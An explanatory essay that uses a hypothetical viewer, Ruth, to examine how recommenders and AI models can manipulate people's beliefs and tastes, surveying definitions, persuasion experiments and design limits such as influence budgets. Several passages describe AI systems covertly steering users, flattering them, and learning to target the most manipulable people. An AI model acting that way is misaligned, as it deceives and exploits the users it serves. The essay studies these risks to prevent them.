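Some familiar kinds of manipulation are not hidden. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026), Robert Noggle's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives nagging, peer pressure and guilt trips as examples. An assistant that sounded hurt whenever Ruth turned off a thriller would be using a guilt trip. Defenders of the view that manipulation must be hidden can reply that if she couldn't resist, the assistant coerced her, and if she could, she simply acted for a bad reason. But even if they are right that this isn't manipulation, she would have good grounds to object to the assistant's behavior.

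The definition also counts secret help as manipulation. Suppose Ruth wants to drink less, and her friends post articles about the calories in alcohol where they know she will see them. If she doesn't know why the articles are there, her friends have manipulated her by this definition, even though she makes a better decision by her own standards. The same would be true of an assistant that quietly moved good dramas up her list because its developers thought variety would benefit her.

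### Influence that leads people astray

Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, defines manipulation as trying to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain ideals, or further short than they already do. The ideals are that her beliefs are true and she attends to the relevant ones, that her desires match what she thinks she has most reason to do, and that her emotions suit the situation.

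This explains well what is wrong with the dull dramas. The company tells Ruth nothing false, since the films are in fact dull dramas, but it has picked them so that she will draw a false conclusion about all other dramas. Noggle finds the same technique in *Othello*, where Iago draws attention to misleading evidence and lets Othello convince himself that his wife is unfaithful.

For Noggle, whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's own view of what is true and appropriate. He compares manipulation to lying, where someone who repeats a falsehood she believes is not a liar. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear is therefore not manipulating anyone, although what he does may be worse than manipulation. Sincere influence can also appeal to emotion. A person who describes starving children vividly because she thinks others should care more about them is not being manipulative.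 By this standard, the honest suggestion could come with a moving trailer. The paid slot would be manipulative if the company wanted Ruth to believe, falsely, that it had chosen the film to suit her, but the studio's payment alone would not make it so.

The quiz shows are harder to judge because a taste can't be false. If Ruth watches another episode when she thinks she ought to go to bed, the company has tempted her into a desire that conflicts with her own judgement. But suppose by the end of the year she prefers quiz shows and sees no reason to watch anything else. Her desires then match her judgement, so it is unclear which ideal she has fallen short of. We could say she has made a mistake only if we had a standard for which tastes are worth having. Noggle's account is therefore better at identifying manipulation of what people believe about their tastes than manipulation of the tastes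 themselves.

In 2025, Noggle proposed a broader version in which manipulation works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be a faulty belief, desire or emotion, or an action against one's better judgement. He uses the last of these to explain nagging and other pressure. But not all pressure probably works this way, since a parent who buys a phone to end weeks of nagging may be making a sensible decision.

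### When nobody means to manipulate

A recommender that tries thousands of menus and keeps those that increase viewing could discover the trick with the dull dramas by itself. If manipulation requires a human intention, nobody has manipulated Ruth, even though her evenings and her false conclusion are the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to cases like this, including dropping the requirement of intention and saying that software manipulates only in a looser sense. The philosopher Michael Klenk suggests that manipulators are people who don't care whether their methods reveal good reasons to the person they influence. That could apply to a developer who rewards a system for viewing time and never checks how the system increases it.

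Micah Carroll, who led the work on Bob and the conspiracy theories, had earlier studied this problem with other colleagues. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, separate four things that a definition might include:

- There is an incentive if changing the person would increase the reward that the system receives in training. This is close to the idea of an influence incentive.
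- There is intent if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. This implies nothing about consciousness and doesn't excuse the developers.
- Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change her.
- There is harm if she would have been better off overall had the system not acted.

| | Incentive | Intent | Covertness | Harm |
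|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest suggestion | Yes, if finding new tastes keeps Ruth watching | Possibly | Low | A wasted evening at worst |
| Paid slot | Yes, if the system earns reward for paid views | The company's, even if the software has none | High without a label | Depends on the film |
| Dull dramas | Yes, if she then watches more thrillers | Only if the system picks them for being dull | High | She misses films she would have loved |
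| Quiz shows | Yes, because she finishes them | Only if the system plans around her changing taste | High | Open to dispute |

An incentive can be present in any of the four rows, so finding one doesn't show whether a system is helping or manipulating its users. It also doesn't prove that the system has done either, since a poorly trained system may never discover how to exploit the incentive. But incentives are worth finding because developers can often change them before a system reaches any users.

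Intent could distinguish a system that hides good dramas from one that knows little about dramas. Carroll and colleagues describe one proposed test, which is to change the system's surroundings and see whether it adapts. Suppose the system receives new evidence that Ruth would love one of the dull dramas. If it promptly swaps that drama for one she would dislike, it is choosing films to put her off. If it is just ignorant, it should keep that drama and look for others like it. However, there is no agreed way to measure intent, and if the definition of manipulation left intent out, a harmful suggestion made once at random could count.

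Carroll and colleagues think influence probably has to be covert to count as manipulation. On their view, influence that a person knows about is persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if they don't. But few people understand how recommenders work, so nearly every recommendation is covert to some degree. Asking users whether they noticed any influence is unreliable, because the question can prompt them to say yes.

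Judging whether influence is harmful requires estimating what would have happened otherwise and choosing whose values to use in deciding whether that would have been better. Some researchers avoid these judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues object that this would include software for teaching mathematics, which is meant to change what pupils believe. They don't combine the four ideas into one definition. They conclude that without an agreed definition or reliable measurements, nobody can rule out that AI systems learn to manipulate people unintentionally.

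### Changes that a person can steer

In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Nora Ammann distinguishes legitimate from illegitimate changes in what people value by how the change comes about, not by whether the new value is good. Ammann's provisional test is how much the person determines the process herself, including whether she can slow, stop or redirect it.

Ammann describes three people who come to love jazz. Daniel finds it boring but suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for weeks until he enjoys it, much like one of Callard's aspirants. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Finley watches a stream of jazz videos from a recommender and becomes obsessed. Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not. Finley's is somewhere in between. Nobody forced the videos on Finley,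 but the change wasn't Finley's idea, and the recommender may have made it harder to stop and reflect.

This test gives a clearer answer about the quiz shows than Noggle's does, because it doesn't require showing that Ruth's new taste is a mistake. She could have closed the app on any evening, but she couldn't redirect the change without knowing about it, and she didn't notice it because it happened in small steps over a year. Telling her halfway through would have given her a real chance to turn back.

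Ammann also argues that AI systems should not prevent legitimate change. This applies to the dull dramas, which are meant to keep Ruth as she is. She tried something new of her own accord, and the company arranged for the attempt to fail. An assistant with too little data about dramas might cause the same failure by accident. Ruth would lose just as much, but a developer who learned of the problem could fix it without giving up anything the company wanted.

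A change can be legitimate even if the person can't turn back. Someone who freely decides to have a child can't stop halfway, but the change in her values is still her own. Self-determination also comes in degrees, and Ammann doesn't say how much is enough. An agent's suggestions will nearly always contribute to a change, so people could agree on the test and still disagree about Finley.

### Approval that the change produced

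Suppose that at the end of the year, the company asks Ruth whether she is happy with her new taste for quiz shows, and she says yes. Carroll and colleagues think it is promising to ask users this question, and also to ask them beforehand how they would like to change. Both methods base the judgement on what users explicitly say they want. But when Ruth says yes, she is judging her new taste by a standard she got from the same process.

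A person's approval of a change is weak evidence that the change was acceptable if she would probably have approved even if it wasn't. Suppose half of the changes an agent might cause are acceptable, meaning that people would have agreed to them beforehand if they had understood them. If people later approve of 90% of the acceptable changes and 30% of the others, approval raises the chance that a change was acceptable from 50% to 75%. If the agent is so persuasive that people approve of 99% of the acceptable changes and 90% of the others, approval raises the chance only to 52%. Disapproval would lower it to 9%, so complaints are much better evidence than praise for such an agent.

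The company could also tell Ruth how the change happened and ask her again. If she objects, her earlier approval depended on not knowing this. If she still approves, that is weaker evidence for the company, because after a year of quiz shows she may no longer care what she gave up.

Even independent approval shows only that a change turned out well, not that the method was acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. The friend may have been right to do it, and the woman may be grateful, but helping her honestly would still have been better.

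Permission given in advance can justify a method in a way that later approval can't, because the agent may have produced that approval itself. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a recommender to influence her to learn more mathematics. Similarly, if Ruth asked for help learning to love opera, her request would make the help legitimate, and her later enjoyment would be evidence that it had worked.

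### What training on approval encourages

Developers who train a language model on users' ratings rely on this kind of approval. Carroll and colleagues warned in 2023 that such training probably gives a model an incentive to win approval by any means. Experiments have since found that it can encourage models to flatter people, agree with their existing views and sound more certain than they should. In the experiment by Williams and Carroll, models also learned to pick out the simulated users who were easiest to manipulate.

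Ruth would most likely end up with an assistant that praises her taste in thrillers, since few people rate compliments poorly. A system that planned further ahead would also have a reason to move her towards quiz shows, if they made her easier to please. How likely that is depends partly on how much an AI can change what people think and want.

### One open conversation and eight weeks of hints

AI systems can be very good at changing people's opinions. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that conversational AI was more persuasive than skilled people who had strong incentives to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found in two survey experiments with 19,145 people that language models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

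Most studies of this kind pay people to discuss a topic the researchers chose. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version secretly instructed to argue against their view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. The others kept the ordinary chatbot, and at the end some of them had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

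The eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. When Velez and colleagues counted answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes, the covert arguments shifted the vote by 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21. The 1-point shift could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), although the shift on the full three-question scale was statistically significant.

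The covert arguments had little effect partly because few people encountered them. Basic income came up in only about 3.4% of the conversations, and 40% of the participants never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added prompts to get people talking about the economy. But even among people who received the arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068. The chatbot's remarks about basic income had a median length of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in an open one. Their brevity may matter, because an earlier study by Hackenburg and others, which Velez and colleagues quote, found that long conversations full of information shifted political attitudes most.

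Some of the difference may also come from timing. Velez and colleagues measured the effect of the open conversation immediately, while the covert arguments often had days or weeks to fade. Among people who had given the chatbot an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey, the covert version had an effect of 0.099. This is still less than a third of the open conversation's effect, and these people weren't a random group, so timing probably explains only part of the difference.

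People who used the covert version rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were less inclined to keep using it, though they sent about as many messages as the others.

A side experiment gives more reason for concern. In the third week, before the main treatment began, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot. One group had a version instructed to view social media favourably, and the other had a balanced one. The favourable version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations, and an effect of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can therefore shift attitudes when it concerns the subject people are already discussing, as it would whenever Ruth asked her assistant for a film.

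Training on approval might also favour hidden influence. Velez and colleagues took 437 opening messages from the covert conversations, generated new replies using the open instructions, and scored the original and new replies with software that predicts which replies people prefer. The covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher. Training a chatbot to maximise that score would push it away from open argument, even though the open argument changed far more minds.

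### Why opinions are a poor guide to tastes

None of these experiments measured tastes. An opinion about basic income depends partly on facts and arguments, which a chatbot can supply in a few minutes. If AI persuades mainly by supplying information, it may have much less power over whether Ruth enjoys a slow film. She has to watch one to find out, and may have to watch several before she enjoys any. An assistant could persuade her to say that slow films are admirable without making them any less boring to her. In that respect, one conversation may change a taste less than the 21-point shift suggests.

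The 1-point shift could underestimate a recommender's influence on Ruth for other reasons. The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to persuade, while a recommender influences what Ruth watches every time she opens the app. It doesn't need to argue, and she would resist less if it led her to quiz shows through a series of programmes she enjoys than if it contradicted her politics. Eight weeks may also be too short for a taste to form or fade.

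Experiments on choices are somewhat closer to the question. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites work by Sabour and colleagues in which conversational agents with hidden objectives steered people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the agents weren't told which tactics to use. But a person can make a bad decision under pressure without changing what they want.

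### What the EU's ban covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned some AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies when the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

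The word "purposefully" raises the problem of software that nobody meant to be manipulative. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), published while the law was still a draft, suggested interpreting the word through incentives, intent and covertness. Intent would distinguish a systematic pattern from a chance event without requiring the software to think like a person. The paper also warned against linking manipulation too closely to covertness, which is a useful but sometimes misleading sign of it.

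The ban clearly allows the honest suggestion. The Act's preamble says that common commercial practices such as advertising are not harmful manipulation in themselves if they comply with other laws, so advertising and consumer law would probably govern the paid slot. The dull dramas and the quiz shows come closer to what the ban describes, since both could distort Ruth's choices without her knowledge. But a regulator would have to show significant harm, and it would be hard to argue that missing some good dramas qualifies. If the company used the same gradual steps to lead her to a betting app and she lost her savings, the harm would be much easier to prove.

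## Design limits on an agent's influence over preferences

Developers can build stricter limits into an agent than the EU's ban imposes, since the ban would probably not stop a streaming company from gradually moving Ruth from films to quiz shows. Researchers have proposed objectives that give an agent less reason to change what people want, and controls that let people direct the agent themselves. Such limits can also block changes that people would welcome.

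### Forecasting an agent's effect on its users

A developer who finds out how a recommender changes people's tastes only after releasing it may be too late to prevent harm. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes forecasting the changes before release. The developer trains a neural network to estimate each person's preferences at the next step from records of the menus people saw and what they picked. Nobody can observe those preferences, so the developer must assume a rule linking them to choices. To test a new recommender, the software takes one person's history, simulates their choice from the new recommender's menu, adds that choice to the history and repeats. The developer combines many such simulations to forecast how the recommender would change people's tastes.

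Carroll and colleagues don't try to define a bad change. They pick two courses that they consider fairly safe: the person's preferences stay as they were, or they develop as they would with random recommendations. They then train the recommender to maximise

score = value by present preferences + value by initial preferences + value by preferences under random recommendations

The terms can have different weights, but the experiments weighted them equally. Suppose a film is worth 7 points to Ruth by each of the three standards, for a total of 21. A quiz show would be worth 7.1 once she had come to like them, but only 3 by each of the other two standards. Its total is 13.1, so the agent keeps choosing films.

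The test used simulated users whose tastes changed according to a version of Bernheim and colleagues' theory of chosen preferences. The simulation made some tastes more predictable than others, so that a recommender could gain engagement by moving users towards them.

| Recommender | By present preferences | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
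| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with the penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

(Rounding explains the small differences between the totals and the sums.) The high total in the last row is expected because the researchers trained that recommender to maximise it. The total of 15.52 for a recommender trained only on the network's simulated users is more encouraging. But the penalty reduced engagement under present preferences by almost 30%, which a company that sells advertising might not accept.

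The penalty would also keep Ruth away from concerts. A concert is eventually worth 7 points to her, but only 2 by her initial taste. If random recommendations would have left that taste roughly unchanged, the concert's total is 11, compared with 15 for popular music. Carroll and colleagues accept that their method will penalise some harmless changes.

### Taking away the reason to steer

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, design the agent's objective to remove any gain from changing people, rather than to penalise change. They call a part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify what it should be like and easy to do harm by deliberately influencing it, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective gives the agent credit for the effects of its actions, except those that come about through the delicate part.

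In the paper's illustration, an agent earns points for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path 10, but someone is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. With a path-specific objective, the agent scores its options as if the person were still on the path, so pushing gains it nothing and it goes the long way. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path.

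For Ruth, the simplest version scores future evenings by her current taste. The agent then has no reason to convert her to quiz shows. It won't take her to concerts either, because they score 2 and popular music scores 5. But if a friend takes her to five concerts, she will enjoy the next one more than popular music, and the agent will start suggesting concerts. An agent that tried to hold her taste constant would resist that change.

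An agent with no incentive to steer people may still change their preferences by accident. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider their method safe only where preferences are "stable", meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. They tested it in a simulation where users grow more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. The path-specific objective slowed the drift in users' interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, but didn't stop it, and even random recommendations caused some drift. A taste for music that grows with listening may be unstable in the same way. The method also doesn't prevent lock-in from missing data, which can happen even when the agent has no incentive to steer people.

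When an agent acts over more than one step, experiments alone can't measure the effects that the objective depends on. A developer can calculate them in a simulation, but only with a good model of how Ruth changes. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. In their simulation, Farquhar and colleagues treated users' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the platform, because they thought a recommender could fairly build loyalty through good service.

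### Five constraints

Kanwal and Tran, who would let an agent influence people within limits, propose five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | How an agent might break it with Ruth |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | Conflict between her wants, goals, identity and values stays within a limit | It keeps tempting her with one more episode when she means to go to bed |
| Reflective endorsement | Her dissatisfaction at the end, judged by her preferences then, stays within a limit | She regrets a year of quiz shows |
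| Bounded influence | Her preferences stay close enough to a baseline | It turns a mild interest in jazz into an obsession |
| Accurate beliefs | Factual errors that affect her preferences don't grow, on average | It shows her only dull dramas |
| Preserved options | The less sure it is of what she wants, the more it keeps her options open | It drops dramas after she has watched three thrillers |

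Kanwal and Tran mention several ways to measure conflict, including Jensen–Shannon divergence. Suppose another episode has a 90% probability under Ruth's immediate wants and a 10% probability under her goals. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.53 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two probabilities are the same.

The constraint on beliefs works well against the company that shows Ruth only dull dramas. Suppose she would enjoy 40% of all dramas but guesses 30%, a squared error of 0.01. If the dull ones lower her guess to 10%, the error rises to 0.09. An honest trial that happened to go badly wouldn't break the constraint, because the limit is on expected error. Kanwal and Tran apply the constraint only to facts, not to moral disagreements, and advise caution where the evidence is poor.

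For the last constraint, Kanwal and Tran draw on empowerment, a measure of how strongly a person's actions determine what happens next. If Ruth can reliably get any of four genres by asking, she has two bits of control, and if the agent cuts the choice to two genres, she has one. They point out that counting external options isn't enough, since an agent could keep all four genres available while making her unable to imagine wanting three of them.

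### An influence budget

Bounded influence is the constraint that most directly limits steering. At each step, the agent's designer measures the gap between the person's expected preferences with the agent and her expected preferences under the baseline. The rule has two parts:

sum of all the gaps ≤ B

each gap ≤ δ

B is the influence budget, and δ is the largest gap allowed at any one step. Suppose Ruth's budget is 0.25. Without the agent, jazz would have stayed at a tenth of what she chooses to hear, but with the agent its share rises.

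| Month | Share without the agent | Share with the agent | Gap | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.30 |

The agent exceeds the budget in month four. Swapping the two middle columns gives a case in which Ruth would have come to like jazz on her own, but the agent keeps her share at 0.10. The gaps are the same, so the agent again exceeds the budget in month four. The rule therefore limits preventing a change in taste as much as causing one.

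δ limits only the size of the gap, although Kanwal and Tran present it as a limit on the speed of change. With δ at 0.15, an agent could raise the share from 0.10 to 0.24 in a single month. To limit speed, a designer would have to cap how much the gap grows each month. A cap of 0.05 would allow the gradual rise in the table but not the sudden jump.

Adding up the gaps also means that a small lasting change can use more of the budget than a large temporary one. A steady gap of 0.05 exceeds the budget in month six, while a gap of 0.24 that disappears after a month never does. This is awkward if Ruth has asked for help learning to love opera, because she wants the change to last.

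The formula also misses some influence because it compares averages. Suppose an agent is equally likely to double Ruth's jazz share to 0.20 or reduce it to zero. Her expected share is still 0.10, so the measured gap is zero, even though the agent is certain to change her taste. Comparing the full range of likely outcomes would fix this.

### Choosing the baseline

Whether an agent keeps to its budget depends on what the designer thinks would have happened without it. If the baseline is random recommendations, the result depends on the catalogue. Random recommendations from a catalogue full of jazz might have raised Ruth's share to 0.24 anyway, in which case an agent that did the same would have used none of its budget. Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations as a stand-in because they couldn't simulate how people would change if they could see all existing content and had full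 control over their own development.

Ruth's initial preferences are easier to record, but they make a poor baseline over several years because the agent would get the blame for changes that came from her friends or her age. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing the agent with a human tutor. An opera assistant could then change Ruth's taste about as much as a good teacher would, without using up its budget.

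A baseline of no intervention also fails when someone's preferences are becoming harmful. If the reversed example involved betting instead of jazz, Ruth's betting would have grown from month to month without the agent. By keeping it steady, the agent would protect her but exceed its budget. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge this problem for addiction, discrimination and violence, where they think intervention may be necessary. Designers would then have to decide which changes count as improvements, which the budget seemed to let them avoid.

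A platform could estimate a baseline by turning off personalisation for a random group of users. This would show how tastes develop on average, but not what Ruth would have done. Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should be more cautious about influence where it is especially hard to say what inaction would mean.

### Measuring preferences and approval

The jazz example uses Ruth's listening as a measure of her taste. But if the agent plays more jazz, jazz's share of her listening rises even if she likes it no better. Conversation has the same problem. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) warns that a user's next request to an assistant may partly reflect the assistant's previous replies. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing what people would do in a fixed situation, such as which album Ruth picks from the same menu of 20 every few months.

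The network that Carroll and colleagues trained estimated preferences well even when they gave it a somewhat wrong rule for how people choose. But it overestimated the performance of the recommender that most needed checking. For a version trained on simulated choices, without the penalty, it estimated a total score of 7.17 when the true score was 3.36. Its estimate for the penalised version was close, at 15.15 against 15.52. The network still ranked the two correctly, so it could help a developer choose between them, but not decide whether either was safe enough to release. The researchers could check these estimates only because they had programmed the users' true preferences.

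Reflective endorsement has the usual weakness of later approval because the agent may have changed the standard Ruth judges by. Kanwal and Tran mention that designers could ask for endorsement over a period instead of only at the end. That would help if she objected halfway through, but less if her standards had changed early. A tight influence budget helps more because it limits how much the agent can change the person who will judge it. If the budget is loose or the baseline is wrong, her approval is much weaker evidence.

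### Profiles that users can read and edit

Ruth could set some limits herself if she could see what the agent had inferred about her. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Meta uses on Instagram and Facebook. It turns recent activity into a list of interests in ordinary language, such as painting or reality TV, and shows users part of the list. Users can add or remove interests, and each edit overrides later inferences until the user changes it.

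When 393 people rated 7,261 of these interests, they judged about 88.5% of them accurate. Of the interests they rejected, 41% came from things they had viewed without being interested, and 29% were passing interests. If people can't correct such entries, a recommender could keep making suggestions based on interests they never had.

A user can also add an interest that nothing in her history supports, so Ruth could add opera before watching any. On the day people added interests, the average user got a matching video for 79.6% of them. Many of those videos would have appeared anyway, but in a randomised test, removing all the features that act on additions lowered same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points.

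People liked 11.55% of the videos that matched their chosen interests and 9.90% of other recommendations, but they skipped the matching videos slightly more often and spent 10% less time on each. Guo and colleagues didn't assign these videos at random, so the differences may have other causes. One possible explanation is that people add interests they would like to have but don't yet enjoy. If so, a recommender that learned only from viewing time would stop recommending opera while Ruth was trying to get used to it, which is a good reason to let her edits override its inferences.

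Edits can also go out of date. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) built a tool for controlling feeds on the social network Bluesky and studied it with groups of seven and ten people. They describe a "preference debt" that builds up when stored rules no longer match what someone wants. If Ruth blocked opera three years ago, her own rule could now lock in her dislike of it. Participants' trust depended less on how much they could express than on whether they could see the system act on their instructions and correct its mistakes.

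*Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prototype that lets people choose whether recommendations rely more on recent or on long-term behaviour. This would let Ruth decide how quickly her old behaviour stops affecting her recommendations. The researchers interviewed 19 people about the prototype but didn't test it on a working feed. A full reset goes further by deleting the profile. That helps if the profile was wrong, but if the agent has already changed her taste, she will probably teach it the same profile again.

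Seeing a profile entry also doesn't tell people how it changes the assistant's answers. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) tested assistants on 20 choices that depend on a person's own priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy. With an unrelated memory, the assistants almost never made the choice for the user. When the memory recorded that the user liked short answers, they named an option without explaining the trade-off in 3% to 38% of answers, depending on the model. A user who saw "prefers short answers" in her profile would be unlikely to guess this. An assistant could show her each entry's effect alongside the entry, or ignore the entry when a choice depends on her values.

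### Switches and labels

An exploration setting lets people decide when they want something unfamiliar. In tests on existing data, *Exploration on Demand* (2025) found that switching exploration on made recommendations more varied and less expected, but conventional methods produced much more relevant lists.

Slokom and Bellogin (2026), in *Beyond Centralization*, ran a live film recommender for 53 days with 22 people, who could switch between ordinary personalisation and a list in which 60% of the films came from varied genres. Participants clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of the varied ones. Slokom and Bellogin conclude that people prefer personalisation but value having the choice. With only 1,867 recommendations, the difference could easily be due to chance. It is also small, which suggests that variety need not make recommendations much less appealing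 to users who choose it themselves. Participants changed their settings 248 times, though volunteers in a study of user control may be unusually keen to use the controls.

Such a switch is least useful to people who don't know what they are missing. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that most controls assume users know what to adjust, but some can tell only that something feels off. Ruth may not feel even that. She wouldn't need to know which genre to ask for if the recommender were turned off at random, as in Rafieian and Zuo's simulation, but she would have to agree to this first.

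Labels reach people who never open a settings page, but their wording matters. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) gave people advice from an AI in a medical setting. People were less likely to follow its wrong suggestions or pick up its biases when they were told its risk of error instead of its accuracy. The ineffective "Sponsored" labels in the ebook experiment showed that someone had paid for a suggestion, but not how the chatbot might mislead people. A label for Ruth's drama could be more specific: "You haven't watched many of these, so this is a guess."
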